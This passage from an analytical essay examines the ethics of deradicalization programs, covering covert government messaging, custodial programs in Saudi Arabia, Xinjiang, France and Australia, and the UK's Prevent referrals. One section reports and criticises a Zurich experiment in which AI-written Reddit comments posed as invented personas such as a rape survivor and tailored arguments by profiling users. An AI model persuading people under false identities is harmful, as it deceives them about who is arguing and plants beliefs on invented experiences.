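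Secrecy in counterterrorism normally protects informants and operations, but RICU's secrecy protected arguments addressed to the public. The unit's defenders usually reply that every democracy keeps some counterterrorism work secret, and that ministers and a parliamentary committee oversee RICU. Outside scrutiny has nonetheless found faults in its judgment. William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2023, found that RICU set a much lower bar for right-wing extremism than for Islamism. According to Statement, the material it had counted as right-wing included documentaries about railways and works by Shakespeare. Officials with such a broad idea of extremism could easily aim a secret campaign at harmless people, who would have no way to complain.

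The third harm is to independent groups. Frances Webber of the Institute of Race Relations told The Guardian that groups working with RICU were in a double bind, because they would lose trust whether they disclosed the government's support or someone else revealed it. Disclosure may be no better for these groups, but it is much better for everyone else, because it lets Muslims who dislike Prevent avoid the groups that take the money. When groups hide the funding, these Muslims have reason to suspect every group, including those that took none. Hayes and Qureshi describe a widespread suspicion that even council grants for equality and social cohesion are Prevent money under another name. In 2026, the family of a man stabbed in Belfast came under similar suspicion when *Statement* asked whether government spin doctors had written their statement praising migrants. The article acknowledges that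 this is unproven.

Collier, Flynn and colleagues (2022) note in *Influence government*, a study of targeted advertising by British public bodies, that people may react very badly when they learn that a public body has secretly used "nudges", which steer choices without forbidding any. Such discoveries can undermine the body's legitimacy and stigmatize the people it targeted. This is a general warning, not a measurement of how the 2016 disclosures affected Muslims' trust in the government.

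### Protecting the messengers

Safety is the strongest reason for secrecy. Shawcross's review, published by the UK government, cites a finding that 78 percent of people who campaign or work against extremism had experienced abuse, harassment or intimidation because of that work. Some Muslims who worked in Prevent had received death threats. An imam who speaks against ISIS takes a risk, and a known link to the Home Office may increase it.

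The danger to messengers justifies hiding the imam's name or face if he wants that. It seldom justifies hiding the government's part, because a film can conceal who is speaking and still disclose who paid for it. The case is harder when an imam must appear under his own name to be convincing and would be in danger if people knew about the grant. The government could then publish its total spending on such films and let an independent auditor check the details, or the imam could turn the money down. Without a specific threat, the danger is a poor excuse for secrecy, and it hardly applies to a stall that gives fundraising advice.

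In most other cases the government could disclose its funding without advertising it. The film would carry no official logo, but the group's website and a public register of grants would name the funder, and staff would answer truthfully if asked. For example, parliamentary papers list EXIT-Deutschland among the services that receive federal money. Most viewers would never look this up, so the film would keep much of the advantage of coming from a trusted messenger, while journalists and rivals could check and tell everyone else. The register should also record who had final approval, because "Supported by the Home Office" would be misleading on a film whose script the Home Office could veto.

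Help for Syria fails even the modest test of answering truthfully when asked. The charities did ask.

### T-shirts that changed in the wash

In August 2011, EXIT-Deutschland anonymously donated 250 T-shirts to a far-right rock festival in the German town of Gera. The organizers liked the skull and nationalist slogan on the front and handed the shirts out. The print came off in the wash, revealing a message that the owner could do what his T-shirt had done, and that EXIT-Deutschland would help him break with right-wing extremism.

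EXIT-Deutschland deceived the organizers, and nobody at the festival had asked for its help. But it used the deception only to get the shirt to people, and it put its name on the message encouraging them to leave the movement. The owner could judge the offer knowing who had made it, probably at home, and throw the shirt away.

In 2015, an agency made a film called *#NotAnotherBrother* for Quilliam, a British group that opposes Islamist extremism. Quilliam knew that some Muslims considered the group anti-Islam, so the agency released the film without Quilliam's name and spread it through Muslim networks on Twitter. Quilliam revealed its role on August 3, within weeks of the release. This was much better than staying hidden for years, but people who had already watched the film had judged it without knowing Quilliam was behind it, and some of them may have missed the announcement.

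### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Over several months from November 2024, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted well over a thousand AI-written comments there, although the forum's rules required users to disclose AI-written text. The accounts they used posed as, among others, a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, a second AI model guessed the user's age, gender and politics from earlier posts to tailor the argument to them. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as a human baseline.

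The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers had argued that AI persuasion was important to study, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the experiment would not have worked if people had known. The last argument resembles Breakthrough's reason for hiding RICU. It is more persuasive in research, where people sometimes agree to take part and learn some details only afterward, but the Reddit users had not agreed to take part.

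The Reddit users had, however, asked strangers to change their minds. They still had good reason to object, because they had not agreed to false information about who was arguing. Hiding the source was therefore wrong even though the arguments were requested, unlike the leaflet from Help for Syria, which nobody had asked for. Some of the Reddit comments also relied on invented experiences. If a user changed his view of sexual violence because of what the invented survivor told him, learning the truth months later would not be enough to correct it. He would also have to remember the conversation and work out which of his reasons still held.

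## Detention, compulsion and re-education

A prisoner in a deradicalization program usually knows who is trying to change his mind, unlike the students at the Help for Syria stalls, but he cannot walk away as freely as they could. Refusing may keep him in prison for months longer. Most programs are voluntary on paper, but the consequences of refusing vary enormously. *Mandatory participation in programs to counter violent extremism* (Cherney, De Rooy and Eggins, 2021) compares the rules in different countries, and four of its examples show the range.

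| Cost of refusing | Program | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mentoring in Norwegian prisons | Radicalized inmates can sign up if they like. Nine of 34 possible clients had done so. |
| Loss of a benefit | Reintegration services in the Netherlands | Staff could not compel former jihadist detainees to take part, so they used help with housing, welfare and jobs as leverage. |
| Later release | Deradicalization in Indonesian prisons | Recent changes to the law make the program compulsory for prisoners who want parole. |
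| Detention | PAIRS in France | A judge can order someone to attend, and a person who refuses risks custody. |

In Britain, the Home Secretary can impose restrictions on people she believes to be involved in terrorism when prosecuting them is not feasible. The restrictions can include a requirement to attend the Desistance and Disengagement Programme, which offers mentoring, psychological support and religious guidance. A person who breaches them can go to prison, so in principle someone who has never stood trial for terrorism could be imprisoned for missing sessions with a mentor.

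### The Saudi center

Saudi Arabia runs the best-known program for people in custody. In May 2003 al-Qaeda attacked three residential compounds in Riyadh and killed 27 people, and the following year the government began sending clerics into prisons. A cleric first asks the prisoner to explain his beliefs, then debates him and teaches him a religious course. The clerics concentrate on *takfir*, the practice of declaring other Muslims unbelievers, which al-Qaeda uses to justify killing them. To graduate, the prisoner must pass an exam showing that he has abandoned his radical beliefs, and psychological and security committees must agree that he is no longer a threat. Passing does not shorten his sentence, according to *Deradicalization Programs in Saudi Arabia* (Casptack, 2015).

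Before release, prisoners spend 8 to 12 weeks at the Mohammed bin Nayef Counseling and Care Center near Riyadh, which opened in 2007. Saudis formerly held at Guantanamo Bay have also gone there. The center offers therapy, art, sports, job training and PlayStations. Newsweek Pakistan describes its philosophy as an "ideological cure" in place of coercion. But the inmates, whom the staff call "beneficiaries", can't leave, though they may well argue freely with the clerics. The New Arab's *Extremism rehab* mentions concrete walls, barbed wire and armed guards around them.

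The government supports the inmates' families generously and in return holds them responsible for the men's conduct after release. It helps single men find wives and pays for the wedding, the dowry, an apartment and a car. Khalid al-Hubayshi, who came home from Guantanamo in 2005, said he might have gone to Iraq if the government had not helped him marry and get his old job back. His account suggests the practical help mattered at least as much as the theology. Holding families responsible is harder to defend, because it puts pressure on the men through relatives who have done nothing wrong.

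The center's experts decide who is fit for release. A detainee kept longer than 12 weeks receives 1,000 riyals (about $267) a day and can challenge the decision in court. Casptack reports that 32 detainees did so and all won. Many observers think the government lost on purpose to look compassionate, but it may instead have had no good legal grounds for holding them. Released men remain on parole and under surveillance.

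### What the Saudi success rates count

In November 2007 Prince Muhammad bin Nayef, who had started the program, said that only 35 participants had returned to militancy, a rate of less than 2 percent. About 3,200 prisoners had taken part, but only 1,500 had been released and so had the chance to return. Among those released, the rate was 2.3 percent, which is still very low. Boucek (2008) cites the same 35 cases alongside an official success rate of 80 to 90 percent. Both figures can be true if most of the failures were still in prison.

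The definition of success has also changed. In 2007 an official said that 90 percent of participants had renounced their radical views. *90% inmates 'return to normal life' after rehab* (Al-Otaibi, 2013) reported the Interior Ministry's claim that nearly 90 percent were able to lead a normal life. *Rehab program helps 3,300 in 12 years* (Bouzayan, 2017) cited the center's own sources as saying that about 80 percent of its 3,300 graduates had settled back into society. Later in 2017 the center claimed that 86 percent had stayed away from jihad for at least ten years, but it could not yet have known this about anyone who graduated after 2007.

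The results for the Guantanamo group were much worse. In 2010 the Interior Ministry acknowledged that 25 of 120 graduates from that group, or 21 percent, had returned to terrorism. Eleven of them joined al-Qaeda in Yemen. One graduate, Said al-Shihri, became its deputy leader and organized the 2008 bombing of the American embassy in Yemen.

These men may have been more committed than the others from the start, or captivity may have hardened them. The authorities probably also watched them more closely and so caught more relapses. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether 25 returns was a good or poor result. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Shura member spots 'need' to revise terrorist rehab program* (2014) reports that Latifah al-Shalan, a member of the Shura Council, which advises the king, wanted the whole program reevaluated after ten years even though its reported overall relapse rate was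 only 10 percent.

### What consent means in custody

An inmate who agrees to see a cleric may be sincere, but almost anyone in his position would agree, so his consent is weak evidence of what he wants. Critics had the same doubt about Beate Zschäpe. Cherney and colleagues say that centers like the Saudi one rely on implicit coercion, because participants have little choice but to consent.

By one test, an offer is a threat if refusing it leaves the prisoner worse off than if the program did not exist. Inmates who decline Norway's mentoring are no worse off than they would be without it. But if a prison starts granting parole only to people who attend a program, it threatens inmates who would otherwise have got parole, even if it calls parole a reward. A Saudi prisoner who is still detained after serving his sentence because he has not convinced the experts is also worse off, and paying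 him $267 a day does not mean he has consented.

The state can imprison a convicted terrorist without his consent, which is a good argument for letting it compel him to attend a rehabilitation program too. A court can order him to attend weekly sessions without calling them voluntary. But the same argument doesn't justify compelling him to believe something, since he can't change his beliefs on command. An exam on his religious views also rewards skillful lying, and al-Shihri passed one.

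This distinction was tested in Canada in the case of Aaron Driver, a convert to Islam whom the police considered dangerous but could not charge. A court put him under a peace bond, an order that restricts people who seem likely to commit a crime. One of its conditions was religious counseling to correct his understanding of Islam. The authorities dropped that condition after a constitutional challenge. In 2016 the police shot him dead as he was carrying out an attack.

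Usman Khan, whom a British court had jailed for plotting a terrorist attack, had to join the Desistance and Disengagement Programme when he left prison. In November 2019 he killed two people at a prison rehabilitation event in London. A former police officer who mentored him spoke of a "suspiciously rehearsed persona". Researchers call this disguised compliance. Khan's case shows that a man can comply with an order to be mentored and still be planning to kill, but it does not prove that the program fails. His mentoring had already ended by the time of the attack, and one researcher regards him as an outlier among the many radicalized offenders Britain has released.

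### Xinjiang

In April 2017 new rules on "de-extremification" took effect in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. The rules listed 15 kinds of conduct as extremist. Some of these harm other people, such as forcing someone to take part in religious activities. Others include wearing a face veil, growing an "irregular" beard and refusing to watch state television, all of which people can do without supporting violence.

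Chinese authorities sent Uyghurs and other Muslims to closed camps, and many outside researchers estimate that at least a million people passed through them. Former detainees have described lessons in Mandarin, political songs and sessions in which they had to criticize themselves. In August 2018, China told a UN committee that it had no re-education camps. That October, well over a year after the mass detentions had begun, it amended the rules to give what it called vocational training centers a legal basis.

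OHCHR (2022), an assessment by the UN human rights office, drew on official documents and interviews with 40 people with firsthand knowledge of the situation in Xinjiang. It found serious human rights violations "in the context of" China's policies against terrorism and extremism (quoted in WorldECR, *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns*, 2022) and concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. It judged allegations of torture and forced medical treatment credible (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang*, 2022). Forty interviews can't establish how common each abuse was, but the government's own rules and documents support the finding that the detention was systematic.

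China says that the centers taught Mandarin, law and job skills to people influenced by extremism, and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. The absence of attacks, if true, would not show that the lessons changed anyone's beliefs, because people in a locked camp cannot carry out attacks whatever they believe. A 2019 Chinese government paper said that the trainees included people whose conduct was not serious enough to be a crime. The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment* records that China firmly opposed the release of the UN assessment.

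In December 2019 a senior official announced that all the trainees had graduated. Some camps seem to have closed. In 2021 Associated Press reporters toured a vast detention center at Dabancheng, on a site previously signposted as a vocational training center. The following year the agency obtained a leaked list suggesting that nearly one in 25 residents of a single county was in prison on terrorism-related charges. Formal imprisonment has therefore replaced at least part of the camp system. The UN office said in August 2024 that many of the laws and policies it had criticized were still in force.

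The Xinjiang camps would fail all six tests that matter for a program's legitimacy even if every allegation of torture were false. The detainees had not asked for re-education and could not refuse it. The definition of extremism was so broad that a beard could count against someone. The method depended on locking people up, and the officials who detained them also decided, usually without a court, when they had changed enough to leave. The government hid the camps and then described them misleadingly.

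Chinese officials have argued that their centers are no different from Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme or France's deradicalization centers. The stated aims are similar, and the British program shares one fault, which is that it can compel people who have not been convicted of a crime. But the British program had about 110 participants in 2019, all convicted or suspected of terrorism or related activity, and they could contest restrictions in court. A legitimate program can have the same name and stated aim as a criminal one, so these are not enough to judge a program by.

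### Programs that nobody joined

The comparison with France is particularly odd because people were free to leave the French center. It opened in September 2016 in a country house at Pontourny, in the Loire region, for radicalized adults who agreed to come. Residents wore uniforms and attended a weekly flag-raising ceremony as part of a ten-month course. The center had room for 25 people but never housed more than nine. By February 2017 all of them had left without finishing the course, and the government closed the center that summer. A program in Spain's prisons also had difficulty attracting participants and closed after only four inmates had signed up.

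EXIT-Deutschland attracts volunteers, but they often need protection from former comrades. Pontourny asked people with no such need to leave home for ten months and salute the flag. Better programs would probably attract more volunteers, but not the most committed extremists, who worry governments most.

France also tried compulsion, secretly starting a pilot called RIVE in 2016 that 14 people had to attend, some of them still awaiting sentencing. PAIRS replaced it in 2018. An evaluation of PAIRS found that some people who were legally required to attend were hostile or indifferent at meetings, while volunteers generally found the program helpful. This difference is better evidence about who volunteers than about whether compulsion works.

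Cherney and colleagues read 311 studies in full and found no sound test of a compulsory program for terrorists or people at risk. They also found no empirical evidence on whether compulsion entrenches extremist views, as many experts fear.

Research on other offenders suggests that compulsion need not ruin a treatment. A series of reviews found that sex offenders who had to enter treatment were no more likely to reoffend than those who chose it. In New Zealand, people who had sexually abused children and were ordered into treatment by a court reoffended less, and later, than similar offenders who were only on probation. But offenders in these programs don't have to give up a religious or political cause, and many extremists already believe that the state is persecuting them and could see an order to attend as proof.

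### Australia's argument about compulsory programs

Australia took up the question after the murder of 15 people at Bondi Beach in December 2025. In May 2026 women and children with links to ISIS began to arrive from Syria, and the return of 32 of them prompted a debate about compulsory programs, according to SBS's *As women linked to ISIS return* (2026). Anne Aly, a government minister who used to work in the field, defended the programs in the Department of Home Affairs' *Television interview* (2026), saying that they are more effective with children and succeed more often in a country like Australia than in one like Somalia. She may be right, but she gave no figures, and Lewis and colleagues found only one usable study of effectiveness for people aged up to 19.

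Australian courts already compel some people to attend deradicalization programs. Cosoleto's *MCG terror plot* reports that a judge ordered Abdul Nacer Benbrika, who had been jailed over a 2005 bomb plot, to attend one while under supervision. The state of Victoria goes further by letting a court impose a "support and engagement" plan on someone it believes is radicalizing toward violent extremism. The state's ordinary programs are voluntary, and the Premier of Victoria's *Countering Violent Extremism To Keep Victoria Safe* says the orders are for people officials cannot engage voluntarily. Victoria's Department of Justice and Community Safety says the plans start with health, housing, work and social ties before turning to beliefs.

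Fiona Patten, a Victorian politician, objected that "if you do not volunteer you get a court order". Her criticism is fair, because the possibility of an order puts pressure on everyone who is asked to volunteer, including people against whom no court would make one. The state could reduce the pressure by telling people at the first meeting what evidence a court would need.

Nobody outside government knows how many people such orders might affect. According to Ta Nea's *More than 200 potential terrorists living in Australia* (2026), about 230 people were in Australian programs in January 2026, and an unknown number had refused or been judged unsuitable. Publishing the number of refusals would show whether Australia has a problem that compulsion could solve.

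Critics on the right and the left object to the programs for different reasons. The Spectator Australia's *Is deradicalisation ‘coercion’?* (2026) describes them as government-run conversion and calls it ironic that Australian states ban conversion practices in other contexts. That description would fit Driver's religious counseling but hardly fits an order to meet a social worker about housing. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, warned that a government could use the word "deradicalisation" against anyone it considers a radical opponent. Victoria's requirement of violent extremism offers some protection against this if judges insist on evidence of a move toward violence and do not treat unpopular opinions as sufficient.

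The federal government had commissioned its own advice years earlier. In *Mandatory participation in CVE interventions*, Cherney, De Rooy and colleagues (2021) told the Department of Home Affairs that compulsory programs may offer no greater benefit than voluntary ones, although the evidence was thin. They considered a program's content more important than whether attendance is compulsory. They saw a case for making participation a condition of parole for radicalized offenders, as long as it is part of a plan to help them return to society and the authorities do not use it as another way to monitor them.

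## The UK's Prevent program and the move from violence to ideas

A court in Victoria can order someone into a program only if it believes the person is moving toward violent extremism. Britain's Prevent program began with a similarly narrow focus, but in 2011 the government extended it to extremist ideas that do not call for violence. More recently, the government widened it again by confirming that it also covers people who are fascinated by violence but have no clear ideology.

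### From terrorism to "fundamental British values"

The government created Prevent in 2003, two years after the September 11 attacks. At first the program dealt only with Islamist terrorism, according to *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025). David Anderson, a senior lawyer, wrote this review as Prevent's interim independent commissioner.

In 2011 a new government concluded that Prevent had failed to confront the ideology behind terrorism, and extended the program to the far right and to non-violent extremism. Its strategy defined extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values", including democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance of different faiths and beliefs. The definition also included calls for the death of British soldiers, but it covers people who have never supported violence. A pacifist who preaches that God's law should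 replace Parliament's vocally opposes democracy, and someone who says publicly that a religion deserves no respect arguably opposes tolerance.

The Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015 then required schools, universities, health bodies, councils, prisons and the police to have "due regard" to the aim of stopping people from "being drawn into terrorism". This duty concerns terrorism rather than extremism, and the Act does not explicitly order teachers to report anyone. But official guidance tells staff to watch for non-violent extremism too, including "divisive or intolerant narratives" that can reasonably be linked to terrorism.

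The police may send a case to a panel for Channel, Prevent's mentoring scheme, only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism. This legal test is stricter than the broad guidance under which teachers report people, which helps explain why the police close so many cases.

In March 2024 the government adopted a narrower definition of extremism for England: "the promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance". The person must also aim to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace liberal parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create "a permissive environment" in which others can do so. Opposing a British value is no longer enough, but the definition still doesn't require support for violence, and the third aim could cover someone who only helps extremists find an audience.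 The definition creates no criminal offense, and the government uses it mainly to avoid funding extremist groups or lending them legitimacy.

Twenty-two years after Prevent began, the Home Office's *Prevent Thresholds Review* (2025) recommended that the government define the program's key principles and clarify its policy on ideology. The principles came out in February 2026. They state that "a clear identifiable ideology is not mandatory" for a referral, according to the Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson’s ‘Lessons for Prevent’ Report* (2026).

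### Who gets referred

In the year to September 2025, Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, 39 percent more than the year before. Henrys's *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent* gives the main categories of concern.

| Concern | Referrals | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No ideology identified | not given | 56% |
| Extreme right-wing | 2,103 | 20% |
| Islamist | 860 | 8% |
| Fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks | 818 | 8% |
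| Several ideologies, none dominant | 353 | 3% |
| Incel | 95 | 1% |
| Left-wing | 32 | 0.3% |

More than half of the referrals concerned people under 18. The largest age group was 11 to 15, with 3,655 referrals, and another 393 concerned children aged 10 or younger. About 18 percent of the people referred had a record of autism, according to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*.

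Channel panels discussed 2,159 of the cases and adopted 1,810, or 18 percent of all referrals. Only 56 percent of the people adopted consented to support, so roughly one referral in ten led to help that the person had accepted.

The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) reports what happened to the 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025. About 80 percent ended before a panel discussed them. Officials passed half of all referrals to other services, such as schools and health care, and decided that another 30 percent needed no further action.

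Panels adopted 17 percent that year, up from 7 percent the year before, mostly because the Home Office changed how it counts adoptions. It used to count a case as adopted when the person consented and now counts it when the panel decides to adopt it. Under the old method, the share would have been about 9 percent, the average since 2015.

The Home Office also reports that 949 of the 1,123 adopted cases that had closed, or 85 percent, ended with no further concern about radicalization. This is not a success rate for mentoring, because panels adopt some people only to find out whether there is a problem. Of those adopted, 616 had not consented to support. Even if every open case and every withdrawal were among these 616, at least 93 of the 949 cases that ended with no further concern would involve people who never agreed to Channel's help.

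### What a closed case can and cannot show

A high rate of closed cases does not by itself show that the referrals were foolish or that the people referred were harmless. A cancer clinic also sends home most of the patients referred to it, but that doesn't mean their doctors were wrong to refer them. And the cases closed with "no further action" include some people whom the police considered too dangerous for Prevent.

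In the year to March 2025, Prevent received about 11 referrals for every person who consented to support, so it affects many more people than it helps. This matters because a referral is less private than a medical appointment. It starts with a police check, and the police keep the record for six years after they close the case.

Many closed cases also suggest that the police were the wrong people to call. The Children's Commissioner found that at least 65 percent of the children's cases referred by schools and colleges went back to schools and colleges once the cases were closed. A worried teacher may have got useful advice from making the referral, but she could have got it without giving the police a pupil's name.

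### Two killers whose schools had warned Prevent

Ali Harbi Ali's school in Croydon, south London, referred him to Prevent in October 2014, when he was 18. His attendance had collapsed, he refused to deal with female staff, and he said he did not want to live among non-believers. He agreed to see a mentor, whom the police had commissioned for seven sessions. They met once, at a McDonald's. The mentor reported that Ali was pleasant and well informed, and that they had dealt with his belief that music and interest on student loans were forbidden. Nobody arranged a second session. The panel closed the case in 2015, and there is no record of the required six-month review.

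In 2016 Ali bought a knife, intending to kill a politician. He used it in October 2021 to murder the MP Sir David Amess. Anderson found that officials had concentrated on particular religious beliefs and neglected Ali's vulnerability to terrorism. He also thought that more sessions might have made no difference, because Ali later admitted to misleading the people who assessed him.

Axel Rudakubana's teachers referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, when he was 13 and 14. In the first referral, they reported that he had admitted taking a knife to school ten times to stab someone and had searched for American school shootings in class. Six days later, the police arrested him for attacking a pupil at his former school with a hockey stick, and he had a knife in his bag. A joint assessment recommended telling the Channel panel about him, but the case officer and a supervisor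 closed the case. In July 2024, he murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport. Henrys reports that officials had closed his case because he had no clear ideology.

In both cases, the focus on ideas drew attention away from signs of danger. Ali's mentor discussed music with him while he was becoming a terrorist, and officials gave more weight to Rudakubana's lack of a cause than to his knife. These errors look more obvious in hindsight than they were, since the police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015 and very few of those people have killed anyone. But it was alarming even at the time that a child said he had brought a knife to stab someone.

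William Shawcross had reached almost the opposite conclusion a year before the Southport attack. In his 2023 review for the UK government, he argued that Prevent should concentrate on ideology again, and that it defined Islamist ideology too narrowly and the extreme right too broadly. He also doubted that people with mixed or unclear ideologies belonged in the program, because he knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by such a person. Anderson points out that, by this reasoning, Amess's killer belonged in Prevent and Rudakubana did not. Few parents would care whether the Southport attack counted as terrorism, but the court did not sentence Rudakubana as a terrorist, so the attack does not strictly refute Shawcross.

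Anderson recommended that Prevent keep accepting people fascinated by extreme violence, and the government agreed. This expansion is easier to defend than the 2011 one, because a wish to kill classmates is much better evidence of danger than an intolerant opinion. But it is less clear that a counterterrorism program should handle such cases. Anderson also proposed connecting Prevent to a broader system for preventing violence. A pilot in nine areas tried to direct about 50 people who had left Prevent to the right service, a small start for a program that receives 10,000 referrals a year.

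### The case for acting before a crime

Defenders of the wider program argue that ideas can precede violence by years. Their best example is Ali, who began to adopt the Islamic State's ideas in 2014 and killed in 2021. In 2014 he had committed no known crime, so the police could not have charged him, but a teacher had noticed him changing. A program that waited for a threat would have missed its only real chance to talk to him.

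Anderson notes that a person may want an Islamic caliphate, or believe that elites are replacing white people, and still reject violence. Such beliefs therefore do not show that most people who hold them are dangerous. They are a reason to look more closely, but a weak one without other signs of danger.

The second argument is that Channel is voluntary. The Home Office adds that a referral creates no criminal record. In the year to March 2025, 77 percent of those aged 41 to 50 whose decision was on record did not consent to Channel's help, compared with 29 percent of those aged 11 to 15, for whom a parent decides. Adults can evidently refuse, even though some feel pressure to accept. But nobody consents to the referral, the police checks or the file, which are all that most people referred experience.

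Prevent's supporters also say that early help costs less than prosecution. The program takes roughly 3 percent of a counterterrorism budget of more than £3 billion, or about £90 million a year. That is about £117,000 for each of the 767 people who consented to Channel in the year to March 2025. The real cost per person is probably much lower, because the budget also pays for a lot of other work, but the figure leaves out what schools and councils spend. Most of these people would never have faced prosecution, so the saving depends on how many serious crimes Channel prevents, which nobody knows.

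In November 2026, the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* reported evidence that Prevent has a positive effect on the people it supports. The auditors called the program inexpensive compared with the cost of an attack, but they could not reach their usual verdict on value for money because it is so hard to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism. People can benefit from a mentor even if none of them would ever have become a terrorist. The same day, Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the program, announced in a headline on its *Community* page that the auditors had found "no evidence that Prevent is effective", which overstates the finding.

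### Speech, equal treatment and records

Amnesty International's *This Is the Thought Police* (2023) argued that the Prevent duty discourages people from expressing lawful opinions and discriminates against Muslims, and called for its abolition. *Students as suspects?*, a 2017 study by Francesco Ragazzi for the Council of Europe, a human rights body, warned that making teachers look for radicalization damages pupils' trust and narrows classroom debate. Referral figures can't measure this harm, because a pupil who keeps quiet about Gaza for fear of being reported doesn't appear in them. His teacher also loses the chance to argue with him.

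Prevent Watch's *Referred for No Ideology?* includes a father's account of his 10-year-old son being reported over an essay on Palestine. Officials decided that the referral was unnecessary, and it took the family more than a year to confirm that the boy's data had been deleted. Such stories need checking, because Anderson found that some of those in the press were true but one of the best known was highly misleading.

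Complaints about Prevent no longer come only from Muslims. Prevent Watch's director, Layla Aitlhadj, told The Muslim News that more people were contacting the group about right-wing referrals, in which officials treated "unpalatable views" as a counterterrorism matter instead of responding to them through teaching.

Several UN experts and committees have accused Prevent of discrimination, and in 2024 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination called on Britain to withdraw the duty. Anderson replied that critics often cite one another and that the referral figures hardly fit the claim that teachers and doctors target Muslims unfairly. He also cited a 2020 survey in which 80 percent of British Muslims supported Prevent, some with reservations, after hearing a neutral explanation of it. More than half had never heard of the program, so the survey is better evidence of what people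 think of the idea than of how they experience Prevent in practice.

The figures are inconclusive. Islamist cases make up 8 percent of referrals, but 63 percent of prisoners held for terrorism-related offenses in June 2024 were Islamists, which suggests that Prevent pays too little attention to Islamism. But where officials recorded ethnicity, 18 percent of the people referred were Asian, about twice the Asian share of the population of England and Wales. Part of that gap arises because Prevent deals mainly with young people, who are more ethnically diverse than the population as a whole.

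A better test of bias is to compare how often panels adopt referrals of people from different ethnic groups. If teachers and police officers report minorities on weaker evidence, panels should adopt a smaller share of those cases. In the year to March 2025, panels adopted 22 percent of referrals of white people, 17 percent of those of Asian people and 14 percent of those of Black people. This could happen because people refer minorities too readily, but also because panels treat far-right cases as more urgent. Officials had not recorded ethnicity in about half of all referrals, so the pattern justifies an investigation but does not yet establish bias.

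### What the courts decided

Two court rulings have limited the program. Salman Butt, who edited an Islamic website, sued after the government named him in a press release about extremist speakers at universities. In 2017 the High Court rejected his claim but held that the program's guidance does not apply to non-violent extremism that creates no risk of drawing people into terrorism. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that one passage of the guidance for universities was unlawful. The passage told them to cancel events with extremist speakers unless they were sure they could fully remove the risk, and the judges thought this gave too little weight to free speech. They rejected Butt's complaint that officials had violated his privacy by collecting information about him.

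In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept records about a boy who was referred at 11 and whose case they had closed years earlier. The ruling did not forbid the police from keeping such records in general. In 2023 the Home Office and the police decided that records should be reviewed six years after a case closes and can be kept for another six if the police still have a reason to keep them. A child whose case closes at 11 could therefore stay on file until he is 23. Anderson says that taking part in Channel does not appear in employment checks and should not normally affect anyone's career. Long retention is also useful, because Amess died seven years after Ali's referral and reviewers needed the old file.

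### Why the program keeps widening

Vague terms are part of the explanation. Teachers must decide what counts as "opposition to fundamental British values" or "susceptible to radicalization", and even specialists disagree. In the year to March 2025, panels in the North West adopted 23 percent of local referrals, compared with 14 percent in the South East and South West. The regions may have received different cases, but the National Audit Office also warns of inconsistent decisions and wants the Home Office to agree on a single view of the thresholds.

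The legal duty then gives every school and hospital a reason to report when in doubt. After a three-year review, the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice wanted the government to reconsider the duty. According to FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges*, the commission found a high rate of unnecessary referrals and warned that staff send young people with complex needs to Prevent because there is "no other system in place to help". If so, repealing the duty would reduce referrals but would not get those young people any help.

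Fear of blame is probably the main reason for needless referrals. After an attack, reviewers look for the person who failed to make a referral or closed a case too soon, but hardly anyone looks for the person who needlessly reported a 10-year-old. In an invented example, a teacher thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a pupil will one day kill someone, and that she would lose her career if he did and she had said nothing. Forty years of work is about 64,000 hours, so staying silent would lose her 6.4 hours on average, while the referral form takes perhaps one. She refers him because she counts only her own time and not the harm to the pupil.

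The figures after Southport fit this explanation. Referrals in January to March 2025, when Rudakubana's case was in court, were 82 percent higher than a year earlier. Over the full year, referrals rose by 54 percent from local authorities, 47 percent from health services and 37 percent from the police, but fell by 7 percent from friends and family. If the publicity had mainly helped people recognize danger, families should have reported more as well. The increase came largely from institutions that an inquiry could blame. Families make few referrals in any year, and the Home Office introduced new forms and training over the same period, so the figures support this explanation but don't prove it. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that fear of missing something also makes school staff "hypervigilant".

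The government's response to Southport adds to the imbalance. Police now need a senior officer's approval to close the case of anyone referred more than once. This is a sensible response to the Rudakubana case, but no comparable rule holds anyone accountable for a needless referral. The nearest thing is a small complaints unit, and the Home Office has promised to report by the end of 2026 on whether it should have legal powers. The Home Office could also have independent reviewers read a random sample of referral forms each year, without knowing how the cases ended, and publish the share they judged needless. Teachers and police officers would then have some reason to worry about making needless referrals as well as missing necessary ones.

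## Consent and reasons as grounds for changing someone's values

Defenders of deradicalization usually say that the client agreed to it, or that the staff only gave him reasons and let him judge them. They also tend to assume that the public agrees with them. Surveys suggest that many people accept these programs, with some reluctance and only on certain conditions.

### How far public support goes

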